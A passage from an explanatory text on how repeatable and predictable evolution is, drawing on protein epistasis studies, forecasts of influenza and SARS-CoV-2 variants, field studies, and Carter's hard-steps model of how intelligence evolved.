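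Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, used the same data to calculate the chance that two runs would follow exactly the same path. The chance is 7.8% if beneficial steps are equally likely and 20.9% if larger improvements are favoured, compared with 0.8% if all 120 orders were equally likely. Including mutations with no effect on resistance raises the number of open paths from 18 to 78, but this barely lowers the chance of a repeat if such mutations rarely spread. The 7.8% falls to 7.4% if they spread 1% as often as beneficial ones, and to 1.9% if they spread equally often, as they would in a very small population.

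Epistasis thus leaves fewer routes open, which reduces what Beatty calls unpredictability for someone who has measured all the combinations. It also increases what he calls causal dependence, because each step depends more on the steps before it. A biologist who tested M182T only in the original gene, for example, would have dismissed it as useless.

The experiment concerned only the order of the mutations, since every open path led to the same version of the gene. Weinreich and colleagues chose the five mutations because biologists already knew they worked well together. Krug (2015), in *How predictable is evolution?*, therefore calls this kind of predictability retrospective. To forecast the evolution of resistance, someone would have to pick out these mutations from all those that could occur.

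### The chance of the same first step

A population newly exposed to a drug may have many beneficial mutations available. In 2005 H. A. Orr calculated the probability that two identical populations would fix the same one first, meaning that it spreads to every member. If n beneficial mutations are available, this probability is 2/(n + 1) on average.

Krug compares the problem to rolling two dice. A pair of fair dice with n sides match with probability 1/n, but loaded dice match more often. Selection loads the dice because, by the 2s rule, a mutation's chance of becoming established is proportional to its advantage s. If all the mutations arise equally often, the probability that mutation i spreads first is its share of the total advantage:

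Wᵢ = sᵢ/(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The probability that both populations fix mutation i is Wᵢ², so the probability that they fix the same mutation is W₁² + W₂² + … + Wₙ².

To average this sum, Orr needed to know how the advantages vary. He reasoned that because organisms are already well adapted, the few fitter mutants come from the extreme upper end of the range of possible fitnesses. For many common distributions, advantages at that end follow an exponential pattern, in which larger advantages are increasingly rare. The shares then vary like the pieces of a stick of length 1 broken at n − 1 random points. The squared length of one piece averages 2/[n(n + 1)], so the sum over all n pieces averages 2/(n + 1).

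With nine beneficial mutations available, two populations should fix the same one first 20% of the time. If all nine were equally likely to be fixed, the populations would match about 11% of the time. Selection almost doubles the repeatability of the first step, but four pairs of populations in five would still start with different mutations.

Besides the exponential pattern, the formula assumes that advantages are small, that all the mutations arise at the same rate, and that one of them spreads before another appears. Das and Krug (2022), in *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*, examined cases where a few mutations have exceptionally large advantages. The chance of a match then falls more slowly as n grows, and in extreme cases it does not fall at all. But the chance also varies widely between sets of mutations drawn from the same distribution. A forecaster would need to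 know the size of the largest advantages in the particular set, because no general formula can predict them.

Of 2,583 single mutations in beta-lactamase, 48 raised resistance to cefotaxime. With 48 beneficial mutations, Orr's formula predicts that two populations will start with the same one about 4% of the time. Das and Krug found that the measured benefits were consistent with the exponential pattern at the lowest dose of the drug, but at three higher doses a few mutations had much larger benefits than the rest. In an experiment that Krug describes, 10 of 12 bacterial populations first acquired the mutation with the largest effect, so at least 45 of the 66 possible pairs (68%) started with the same mutation.

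### Ancestral proteins and permissive mutations

Resistance can evolve within weeks, but other protein changes happened hundreds of millions of years ago, and biologists study those with ancestral protein reconstruction. They compare a protein's sequence in many living species, infer the family tree, and calculate which amino acid each ancestor most probably had at each position. They then make a gene for the inferred protein and test what the protein does. Because some positions remain uncertain, researchers often test a second version with a plausible alternative at every uncertain position. If both versions behave alike, the uncertainty probably does not affect the conclusion.

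Joseph Thornton's group has applied this method to steroid receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones. Its best-known finding concerns the receptor for the stress hormone cortisol (Li, Majic and Westmann 2026, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*). The receptor needed a particular mutation to become highly specific to cortisol, but could tolerate it only after another mutation, called permissive, had occurred. Permissive mutations in this receptor had no apparent effect on its function when they arose, so selection for the new function could not have favoured them in advance.

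The receptor's history could still have been likely if many other mutations would have had the same permissive effect. In 2014 Michael Harms and Thornton searched thousands of variants of the ancestral receptor for such mutations, but found only permissive mutations from its actual history.

In 2017 Tyler Starr, Lora Picton and Thornton found many more alternatives in another part of an ancient steroid receptor, the part that recognises DNA. They reported hundreds of sequences that could perform its later function at least as well as the one that evolved. All of them needed permissive mutations first, though not always the historical ones. The alternatives a population could have reached depended on which of the sequences with the old function it started from. Someone might therefore have predicted the new function but not the sequence that would produce it.

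Some new functions are also easier to reach than others. Li and colleagues describe experiments on large libraries of ancestral receptors and the DNA sequences they might bind. Some binding preferences were far more common than others among the possible variants, and which ones were easy to reach by mutation depended on the starting sequence. These biases favoured the preferences that later evolved. Knowing these biases would have improved a forecast, but the forecaster would have had to test the ancestor to learn them.

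### Six proteins, four runs each

Reconstructing ancestral proteins can show that history depended on an earlier mutation, but that history happened only once. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) combined reconstruction with replay experiments. They studied the BCL-2 family of proteins, which help control whether an animal's cells destroy themselves. Human MCL-1 binds two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while human BCL-2 binds only BID. Reconstruction indicated that their common ancestor bound both and that the BCL-2 lineage later lost the ability to bind NOXA.

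The team began with the two human proteins and four reconstructed ancestors. Three of the six bound both BID and NOXA, and the team selected these to keep binding BID but stop binding NOXA. The other three bound only BID and were selected to gain NOXA binding. Each protein went through four separate runs, 24 in all. In each run, a virus that infects bacteria carried the protein's gene and could multiply well only if the protein had the required binding. Each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

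All 24 runs produced the selected function, but the amino-acid changes were much less repeatable. Across the runs, 100 new amino-acid states (a particular amino acid at a particular position) reached a frequency above 5%, and 73 of them appeared in a single run. Only four arose in more than one run and from more than one starting protein.

The figure of 73 somewhat exaggerates the role of accident because it pools runs with opposite targets. A mutation that helps a protein lose its ability to bind NOXA is unlikely to appear in one selected to gain it. Among runs with the same target, two from the same protein differed, on average, at 78% of their acquired states, and two from different proteins at 92%.

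Xie and colleagues used the first kind of comparison to measure the effect of chance and the second to measure the additional effect of contingency, by which they meant dependence on the starting protein. They measured both as increases in genetic variance, the probability that two versions drawn at random differ at a variable site. Chance raised it by 30% on average, and different starting points raised it by a further 80%. The effect of the starting point was larger for more distantly related proteins, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. For the two human proteins, whose lineages separated before the last common ancestor of all animals, the starting point had about three times as much effect as chance.

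To find out why the starting point mattered, the team inserted mutations that had produced the new function in one protein into the others selected for the same target. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations did not produce the function. The one successful transfer involved the two most similar proteins. Earlier changes had made the mutations harmful or ineffective in the other proteins, much as M182T does not help a beta-lactamase that lacks G238S.

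Chance had a different source, since several sets of mutations could produce the same function in one protein. When the team selected human MCL-1 to stop binding NOXA, all four runs acquired the mutation V189G. V189G worked only in combination with other mutations, which differed between runs.

A protein's history could occasionally prevent it from evolving a new function altogether. Xie and colleagues selected proteins to bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. Human MCL-1, which binds both, evolved it readily. Two versions of BCL-2 that had earlier evolved to bind both died out under the same selection, so the proteins' shared starting function was not enough to predict these outcomes.

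Evolution in wild populations was probably even less repeatable, because the experiment combined huge populations, strong selection and high mutation rates, all of which favour the same outcome in every run. But a natural BCL-2 protein interacts with many proteins in the cell besides these two, and the requirements of those interactions might have ruled out some of the solutions that worked in the laboratory. Xie and colleagues also expect more repeatability in proteins with stricter requirements, such as enzymes.

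### How long knowledge of a mutation lasts

If older differences matter more, a measurement made today should gradually become less useful for prediction. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured how fast this happens in the DNA-binding part of steroid receptors. They used seven reconstructed ancestors and two living proteins, spanning 700 million years. In each protein, they made all 19 possible amino acid replacements at each of 76 positions, 1,444 mutations in total, and measured how well each mutant switched on a glowing marker in yeast.

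Sixty per cent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different proteins, and 22% were helpful in some and harmful in others. Most of the mutations with a constant effect destroyed function in every protein. Only 5% left the protein working and had an effect that did not vary detectably.

For 92% of the mutations that changed, the effect drifted gradually, with no consistent direction. Park and colleagues could therefore estimate a half-life for each one, the amount of change in the rest of the protein that halves the correlation between the mutation's old and new effects. If the half-life is 20% sequence divergence, the correlation falls to one-half after 20%, one-quarter after 40% and one-eighth after 60%. The actual half-lives ranged from 3% to practically unlimited:

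| Half-life of the mutation's effect | Share of mutations | Variation in present effects predictable from the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% divergence | About 25% | 10% |
| 50% to 200% | 20% | 68% |
| Above 200% | 54% | 98% |

The last column compares the human cortisol receptor with the ancestor of all steroid receptors. The bottom row is less encouraging than it looks, because mutations that always destroy the protein are highly predictable. That row helps a forecaster rule out changes more than choose among the workable ones.

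Mutations with short half-lives had only brief opportunities to spread. On average, a protein could tolerate such a mutation in only 2.4 of the nine backgrounds. Of those that the ancestor of steroid receptors could have tolerated, 90% became too harmful in at least one of its descendants. These lost opportunities leave no trace in the sequences of living species, so a study of only the mutations that spread would underestimate how strongly evolution depended on history.

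The decay is fairly regular. Measurements in five of the nine proteins were enough to predict most of the variation in how quickly mutations' effects changed, although neither a mutation's position nor its type predicted it well. A biologist could therefore estimate how soon a forecast will become unreliable, even if they couldn't make a better one. But Li and colleagues caution that in such assays, a receptor that works in yeast might fail in an animal.

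### A rugged landscape with easy routes up

Epistasis makes a population's route depend on its history, and it might also trap the population on a low fitness peak. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine neighbouring DNA positions in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. With four possible bases at each position, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 versions, compared with Weinreich's 32. The team grew the new versions together with the drug and measured the fitness of 99.7% of them by how much more common or rare each became.

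The landscape had 514 peaks, and 408 of them were less fit than the original gene. Only 74, or 14%, were high. Yet when Papkou and colleagues simulated evolution by selection, more than three-quarters of the populations reached a high peak, because uphill paths led to a typical high peak from 69% of the variants but to a typical low peak from only 28 variants. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023) compares the shape of the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn.

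This weakens one argument for contingency, because even in a landscape with hundreds of peaks, the fitness a population reaches need not depend on luck. The exact mutations are still hard to predict, because most populations could reach several high peaks and which one they climbed was a matter of chance. In Weinreich's landscape, a few paths led to one peak, so both the path and the endpoint were fairly predictable. In this landscape, a forecaster could expect high resistance but would struggle to predict the sequence.

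The number of open paths is only part of the difference, because there were also many more peaks to reach. Among variants five steps from a peak that they could reach, 21% of the shortest paths went uphill all the way, not much more than Weinreich's 15%. The malaria parasite's version of the same enzyme is closer to Weinreich's case. In *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance*, simulated populations used 83 paths to three endpoints, but five paths accounted for about 80% of runs and one endpoint for 88%.

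Papkou's landscape covers only three amino acids and one dose of one drug. Li and colleagues point out that peaks can move when temperature or drug concentration changes. High fitness may therefore be easy to reach in one environment but hard to reach in another.

### Changing environments and generative models

A population may also carry the effects of one environment into another. In *Evolutionary Hysteresis*, Piszkin and Vural (2025) borrow the term "hysteresis" from physics for this kind of path dependence. Iron shows hysteresis because its magnetisation at a given field strength depends on whether the magnetic field is rising or falling.

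Their simplest model has two genes, each with a type 1 and a type 2 variant. Fitness is 1 + 2s with type 1 at both genes, 1 with type 2 at both, and 1 + s − J with a mixture, where J is the penalty for a mismatch. If s is 0.1 and J is 0.2, these values are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. A population with type 2 at both genes would be fitter with type 1 at both, but it has to pass through the less fit mixture to get there. If conditions reverse, so that s is −0.1, the values become 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, and a population with type 1 at both genes is stuck in the same way. Two populations in the same environment can therefore have different variants because they used to live in different environments.

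Piszkin and Vural then examined two decades of DNA samples from a bacterium in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. For about 65% of the genetic variants whose frequency rose and fell with the seasons, the frequency at a given water temperature depended significantly on the time of year. This is evidence of memory in a wild population, but not necessarily of epistasis, because their simulations produced the same pattern without epistasis when conditions changed faster than the population could adapt.

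Evolution over much longer periods is out of reach of experiments, and several groups now simulate it with generative models. Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*, explain how these work. A model learns from the sequences of one protein in many species which amino acids occur at each position and which tend to occur together. It then gives any new sequence a score, which in the simplest version is

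score = sum of a term for each amino acid + sum of a term for each pair

The pair terms represent epistasis. Researchers use the score in place of fitness, mutate a sequence at random, and let the score determine which changes are likely to persist.

A model of this general kind can search paths too numerous to test one by one. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* considers two beta-lactamases that differ at 163 positions, instead of Weinreich's five, so the mutations could occur in more than 10²⁹¹ orders. Randomly chosen paths passed through sequences that a protein language model rated as implausible, but a guided search found ten paths on which every intermediate looked about as plausible as the two ends. These paths only had to keep the protein working, which is a weaker requirement than improving it at every step. They show that a route probably exists,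 but not that evolution would be likely to take it.

Rossi, Di Bari and colleagues (2024), in *Fluctuations and the limit of predictability in protein evolution*, used simulations to study how long an ancestral sequence influences its descendants. The ancestor accounted for most of the differences between runs at first, but its influence eventually faded. That influence lasted longer when the ancestor's amino acids were more tightly linked by epistasis. This is compatible with Xie's finding that history matters more over time, because the changes that descendants accumulate replace the distant ancestor as the background on which new mutations act.

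The simulations can only be as good as the scores, and Bisardi and colleagues list the uncertain relation between score and fitness among the field's open problems. The models are also trained on sequences that evolved, so they may score too low the workable proteins that no lineage happened to reach.

Researchers know every intermediate step in a simulation, unlike in natural history. In *Reconstructability of evolutionary intermediates in generative epistatic landscapes*, Netti and Weigt (2026) used this to test how well they could infer the midpoint of a simulated path from its two ends. They did better where the landscape permitted few mutations, because fewer routes connected the two ends. Where many mutations were possible, the ends soon contained too little information to identify the route. The most probable midpoint matched the true one at the most positions, but its overall score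 was unrealistically good, so Netti and Weigt recommend producing a range of plausible intermediates, each with a probability, instead of one best guess.

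## Forecasting evolution before it happens, 2014 to 2026

Netti and Weigt knew both ends of each path and had to infer the middle, whereas a forecaster knows only the start. Explaining a known outcome is also easier than forecasting one, because a biologist can search for whichever cause fits the result. A forecaster has to choose an outcome, or give each possible outcome a probability, beforehand. *Wolbachia versus dengue* tries to predict how dengue virus will respond to mosquitoes carrying a protective bacterium. It warns that small details can often change the result so much that biologists can't make sound predictions before the event, except in simple cases such as insecticide resistance.

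*Towards evolutionary predictions* reports that researchers now make evolutionary forecasts in medicine, biotechnology and conservation. The most thoroughly tested forecasts concern viruses, which evolve fast enough for researchers to check hundreds of predictions.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than a simple baseline, usually the assumption that nothing will change. Suppose a virus variant makes up 20% of infections now and 50% a month later. The no-change forecast is wrong by 30 percentage points, and a model that predicted 44% is wrong by six. If the variant had stayed at 20%, the baseline would have been perfect, so researchers average the errors over many forecasts. For traits that fluctuate, they often report r² instead, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

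Most tests are retrospective. Researchers pick a past date, give the model only earlier data, and compare its forecast with what happened next. The test is fair only if the model gets no information that was unavailable on that date. A virus sample that a doctor took in January may not appear in a public database until April, so a test that selects samples by collection date can give the model data that no forecaster had at the time.

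### The 2014 influenza model

The World Health Organization chooses influenza vaccine strains about a year before the season they are meant for. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that forecast the evolution of influenza A/H3N2 over that interval. It used the sequence of haemagglutinin, the surface protein that most protective antibodies target.

The model first estimates each strain's fitness from its mutations. Changes in the epitopes, the parts of the protein that antibodies bind, count in a strain's favour because they may help it escape immunity. Changes elsewhere count against it because they are more likely to damage the protein. In simplified form,

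fitness = a × epitope changes − b × other changes

where data from earlier strains determine the weights a and b.

The second step projects each strain's frequency a year ahead. The model multiplies the current frequency by e^f, where f is the strain's estimated fitness, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose strain A has f = 0 and makes up 70% of the viruses, and strain B has f = 1 and makes up the other 30%. Multiplying gives 0.70 and 0.82, and rescaling gives predicted frequencies of 46% for A and 54% for B.

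Finally, the researchers compare the projection with the next season. They score each clade, a group of strains with a common ancestor, by adding up the frequencies of its strains. If B's descendants make up 40% of the viruses, the model correctly predicted that B would grow, but its projected frequency was off by 14 percentage points.

The model correctly predicted growth for 93% of the clades that grew and decline for 76% of those that shrank, according to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*. Both figures are needed because predicting growth for every clade would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. They measure only whether the predicted direction was right. Bazykin (2014) called the predictions surprisingly good for such simple assumptions, but questioned whether the number of epitope changes is a good measure of escape from antibodies and whether all other changes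 are harmful. Later models therefore added laboratory measurements of how well antibodies block different strains, as *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (2024) describes.

*Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* (2014) used a rival to Łuksza and Lässig's method that required no knowledge of influenza proteins. It relied on the local branching index, which is high where a virus's family tree has many recent branches nearby, assuming that fit strains leave many descendants. In many years the two methods picked very similar sequences. In the other years, sometimes one was closer to the future population and sometimes the other.

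### Rising mutations that stopped rising

These successes suggested that fitness differences between influenza strains last long enough to be used in forecasting. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021) tested this by checking whether mutations that had been spreading continued to spread. In H3N2 sequences from 2000 onwards, they found 120 amino-acid changes that had risen from near zero to a frequency of about 30%. The average frequency of these changes then levelled off immediately, although it should have kept rising if selection had been driving most of them upwards. Two months later, a mutation's frequency was about as likely to have fallen as to have risen.

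The long-run fate of these mutations was no easier to predict. Under neutral theory, a mutation's chance of eventually taking over equals its current frequency. Mutations in H3N2 followed this rule closely. Those in H1N1pdm, the influenza virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, took over somewhat more often than their frequency implied.

Influenza is nevertheless under strong selection, and its surface proteins change much faster than drift alone would allow. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues simulated viruses under selection and found them more predictable than H3N2, even when beneficial mutations competed strongly. The simulations came close to H3N2's unpredictability only when the fitness landscape changed about 40 times in the time a mutation takes to spread, and even then they resembled H1N1pdm rather than H3N2. A mutation's advantage may disappear quickly in H3N2 because competing strains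 become equally fit, or because the mutation evades the immunity of only a small part of the population.

The team also explained how a method could choose good vaccine strains without predicting which mutations would spread. The strain with the highest branching index was one or two amino acids closer to future viruses than a randomly chosen strain. But the consensus sequence, made up of the most common amino acid at each position in current strains, did at least as well without any estimate of fitness, so a random strain had been too easy a baseline. In 19 of 48 periods, the strain with the highest index had exactly the consensus sequence.

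These tests supported only part of Łuksza and Lässig's reasoning. Mutations at the epitope positions on their list had no clear advantage over others at the same frequency. However, the number of probably harmful mutations a strain carried did help predict which mutations would take over.

### Influenza from three to twelve months ahead

Errors grow with the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, measured this for H3N2 from 2005 to 2019. Their model combined the branching index with the count of probably harmful mutations. The table shows the model's average error for clades that started at a frequency of 10% or more, first with the usual delay of about three months before sequences become public, then as if there were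 no delay.

| Forecast horizon | Error with usual delay (percentage points) | Error with no delay (percentage points) | Distance from actual viruses with usual delay (amino acids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 15 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 9 months | 19 | 16 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 20 | 20 | 6.8 |

Some errors were much larger than the averages. At twelve months, the model overestimated one clade by 78 points and underestimated another by the same amount. The table shows how error grows, but it doesn't show how much better the model is than a no-change forecast.

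Immediate access to every sequence would cut the average error of three-month forecasts by almost a third, but it would make no difference to twelve-month forecasts. Shortening the usual delay from three months to one even made the twelve-month forecasts worse on average. Huddleston and Bedford suspect that their model already overrates large clades and that extra sequences strengthen this bias. They conclude that the most effective remedy is to produce vaccines faster. Messenger-RNA vaccines could allow the WHO to decide six months ahead instead of twelve, which would reduce the average error from 20 points to 15 even with the same model.

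The recent *FluEvoFormer* uses a generative model to help choose vaccine strains, but its developers recommend such models only as a supplement to laboratory tests.

### SARS-CoV-2 up to a month ahead

Forecasters of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, have mostly attempted shorter horizons with far more data. Their standard model assumes that each variant has a constant growth advantage. With only two variants, if f is the frequency of one of them and s is its daily advantage, then after t days

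f(t)/(1 − f(t)) = f(0)/(1 − f(0)) × e^(st)

A variant that starts at 10% with a growth advantage of 0.10 a day should reach 69% in 30 days. If its true advantage is 0.08, it will reach 55%. A small error in the estimated advantage can therefore put the forecast off by 14 percentage points within a month.

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested this model on the variants of 2022, using only the sequences available on each forecast date. Their baseline assumed that frequencies would stay as they were in the latest seven days with data. Average errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

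| Country | Model, same day | Baseline, same day | Model, 30 days ahead | Baseline, 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| South Africa | 4.3 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| Vietnam | 8.6 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 33.2 |

The model at least halved the baseline's error in every case. Its typical error was much smaller than these averages. For the United States at 30 days, most predictions were nearly perfect and a few were badly wrong, so the median error was 0.7 points. Abousamra and colleagues found that estimates of a variant's growth advantage changed sharply during its first one to three weeks. The forecasts were therefore least reliable when a new variant was emerging, which is when health authorities most need them.

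More sequencing improved the forecasts only up to a point. The United States collected about two million sequences in 2022 and South Africa about 16,000, but their 30-day forecasts had similar errors. When the team tested smaller samples of the British and Danish data, 1,000 sequences a week were enough to minimise the 30-day error.

Most countries have since had fewer sequences to work with. American laboratories reported about 2,900 a day in 2022 but only about 265 in 2024, according to MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*. They made retrospective forecasts for 106 weeks between 2022 and 2024 with 12 models that shared information between states. Overall, these models beat the baseline, and by the most in states with plenty of data. The test was slightly easier than a real forecast because the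 team classified all the viruses with a family tree from November 2024, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

A real-time test was less encouraging. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, describe a project in which teams submitted predictions every Wednesday, extending ten days ahead. Between October 2024 and June 2025, most of the five models performed about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. The baseline was demanding because it was itself a growth model, fitted to the whole country and applied equally to every state. Models built only for California, with local data, did better than those covering all states.

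The teams had to work with incomplete data. In February 2025, a clade called 25A appeared to have jumped from below 25% to 50% outside California in the latest available week. Once the delayed sequences arrived, they showed a much more gradual rise.

### Finches and stick insects

Wild animals reproduce far more slowly than viruses, so biologists need decades of records to test predictions about them. Peter and Rosemary Grant followed Darwin's finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major for 30 years. *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* (Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, 2020) reports that past beak sizes in one species, the medium ground finch, accounted for only about 14% of the variation in later ones.

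The cause was droughts that nobody could foresee, like the flood in Scriven's example, rather than ignorance of selection. Droughts change the mix of large and small seeds, which determines which beaks work best. A biologist who knew which seeds would be available could have made a much better forecast.

The stick insect *Timema cristinae* proved much more predictable. Some are plain green, which hides them on broad leaves, and others have a white stripe that hides them on needle-like leaves. In 2018, Patrik Nosil and colleagues reported that the frequencies of the two forms rose and fell so regularly from year to year that past values accounted for about 90% of the variation.

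The likely explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a form's fitness depends on how common it is. Birds and other predators seem to concentrate on whichever form they meet most often, so the common form declines and the rare one recovers. In an experiment, striped insects did very well when they began as 20% of the population, but the results varied without a clear pattern when they began as 80%. Biologists therefore do not yet know the exact relation between frequency and fitness.

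The 90% figure measures how well a fluctuation repeats, and the researchers calculated it from past records. It does not mean that anyone could predict a new form of the insect. Frequency dependence does support a modest long-term expectation that both forms will persist. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* reports that this kind of selection and the movement of insects between host plants maintain both forms in most populations.

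### One plant in 30 gardens

In 2017 an international group began an outdoor experiment that could show whether the same population would evolve differently in a second run, which a record from one island cannot show. *Rapid adaptation and extinction across climates in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments* (Wu, Bellagio and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers sowed 12 trays at each of 43 sites in Europe, the Levant and the United States with the same mixture of 231 natural strains of the small annual plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, then left the plants to reproduce. Thirty sites produced at least one new generation and usable data. At six others, every plant died within months.

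In 24 of the 30 gardens, genetic changes were significantly similar across trays. The average correlation between trays was only 0.29, though it reached 0.78 in Mallorca. Trays in the same garden shared founders, soil and weather, so much of the difference between them must come from chance or measurement error. No model based on climate could predict that part.

The team then tried to forecast the first generation's changes in each garden from the results in all the others. The baseline used only the difference between the garden's climate and each strain's home climate, and its r² ranged from 0 to 10.1%. A model that used genetic variants associated with climate did slightly better, at 0 to 10.9%. Adding estimates of each strain's maximum fitness and tolerance of other climates raised the top of the range to 29.3%. Even the best model left most of the variation unexplained over a single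 generation, although selection was clearly acting.

Predictability also varied with climate. It was low in cold, wet gardens, where most plants survived and selection was probably weak. It rose between average annual temperatures of 14 and 17 °C, then fell sharply above 18 °C. In warm gardens, populations that changed erratically at first were more likely to die out. Extreme heat may kill so many plants that chance has a large effect on which strains remain.

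### Which limits more data would ease

Nosil and colleagues separate two reasons why forecasts fail, both of which affect most forecasts. They use the term "data limits" for cases where selection is pushing a population in a definite direction but biologists know too little to work out which, and "random limits" for cases where the outcome depends on genetic drift or chance mutations.

Incomplete data about the present is the easiest limit to overcome. Faster sequencing would have corrected the false jump in 25A, and it substantially improves influenza forecasts three months ahead. It helps little with forecasts twelve months ahead, because most of their error comes from events after the forecast date.

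Chance mutation is much harder to deal with. All the virus models described here forecast the growth of variants that already exist, and the American project deliberately excluded new clades because their appearance is too random. *First detection and transatlantic introduction of Influenza A(H3N2) subclade K (J.2.4.1)* describes an H3N2 variant that emerged and spread rapidly in Europe and East Asia in late 2025. A year earlier, a forecaster could at best have predicted the growth of the clade it arose from. More data can help biologists estimate how often useful mutations occur and detect them sooner, but not predict which one will come next.

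This limit matters less when a population already contains the variants it needs. In *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue*, researchers simulated *Arabidopsis* populations facing environmental change. When many genes influenced the trait under selection, the outcomes were fairly predictable, including extinction under extreme change. When one gene controlled the trait, a population sometimes survived because a single genotype happened to suit the new conditions.

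Better climate records and models would improve forecasts for finches, but only over a limited period if the environment is chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the result, even without any randomness. If an error doubles every generation, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 generations, since 2^3.3 is roughly ten. The same problem can arise on a rugged fitness landscape, where a slight difference in starting point may lead a population to a different peak.

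Frequency-dependent selection limits prediction largely because biologists have too little data. They could measure how well striped stick insects survive at many frequencies instead of two and put the resulting curve into their models. This would show whether the regular fluctuations are likely to continue if one form becomes unusually rare.

Forecasting is more complicated when organisms alter their own environment. Each SARS-CoV-2 variant leaves immunity in the people it infects, which lowers its own fitness and that of similar variants. The constant growth advantage in the standard model is therefore only a short-term approximation. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* instead calculated fitness from the number of people still susceptible to each variant, using records of past infections, how well one variant protects against another, and how quickly immunity fades. The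 calculated turning points closely matched the actual rise and fall of variants between 2022 and 2023.

Better data on immunity could therefore improve forecasts for variants that scientists have already identified. To forecast several years ahead, however, they would also need to know which variants will infect people in the meantime, and some of those do not exist yet.

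## Was human-level intelligence likely to evolve?

We have only one case from which to judge whether evolution was likely to produce human-level intelligence, meaning the kind that can build a technological civilisation, whereas virologists can check a forecasting method against hundreds of variants. Our one case is also biased, because if no such species had evolved on Earth, nobody here would be asking the question.

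Philosophers call this bias an observer selection effect. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) illustrates it with a farmer who sets a trap to find out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn. The farmer catches a mouse, which seems to count against rats, unless the trap is too small to catch one. Similarly, we cannot infer from intelligent life on our planet whether such life is common, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

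### Carter's argument from timing

Carter instead looked for evidence in the timing of human evolution. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason for the two timescales to be similar, since the Sun's lifetime depends on physics and the pace of evolution depends on biology.

If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared much earlier. With an average wait of one billion years, for example, the chance of waiting more than 4.5 billion years would be about 1%. Carter therefore preferred the explanation that the average wait is far longer than the life of a star. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable.

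Carter estimated that evolution had taken tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had always pushed towards the present outcome. He did not think that natural selection was slow, but it favours immediate advantages, which change with the climate and with other species. Some developments may therefore need a rare combination of circumstances.

In Carter's model, the route to intelligence includes a few "hard steps". Once the previous step is complete, each has a small, constant chance of happening per year, and the average wait for it is longer than the planet's habitable period. If there were two such steps, each with an average wait of 100 habitable periods, about one planet in 20,000 would complete both in time.

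Now consider only the planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period T. On average, step k falls at

kT/(n + 1)

A very unlikely step is about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the dates of the steps behave like n points placed at random on a line of length T. These points divide the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length.

Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, and recent estimates give it roughly another billion habitable years, so T is about 5.6 billion years. With four hard steps, the formula gives the following dates, in billions of years after Earth formed:

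| Step | Average date in the model | Possible match | Approximate date of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | Origin of life | By 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Between 1.7 and 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus | By 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 | Humans | 4.6 |

Carter had assumed a habitable period of ten billion years, which allowed only one or two hard steps. After other researchers shortened that estimate, he reconsidered the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

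### Why the dates say so little

The dates fit well, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how improbable each step was. A single hard step falls at T/2 on average whether its expected wait is ten habitable periods or a million. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the economist Robin Hanson's comparison to picking locks by trial and error within one hour. In the rare successful attempts, a lock that normally takes 100 hours to pick takes about as long as one that normally takes ten.

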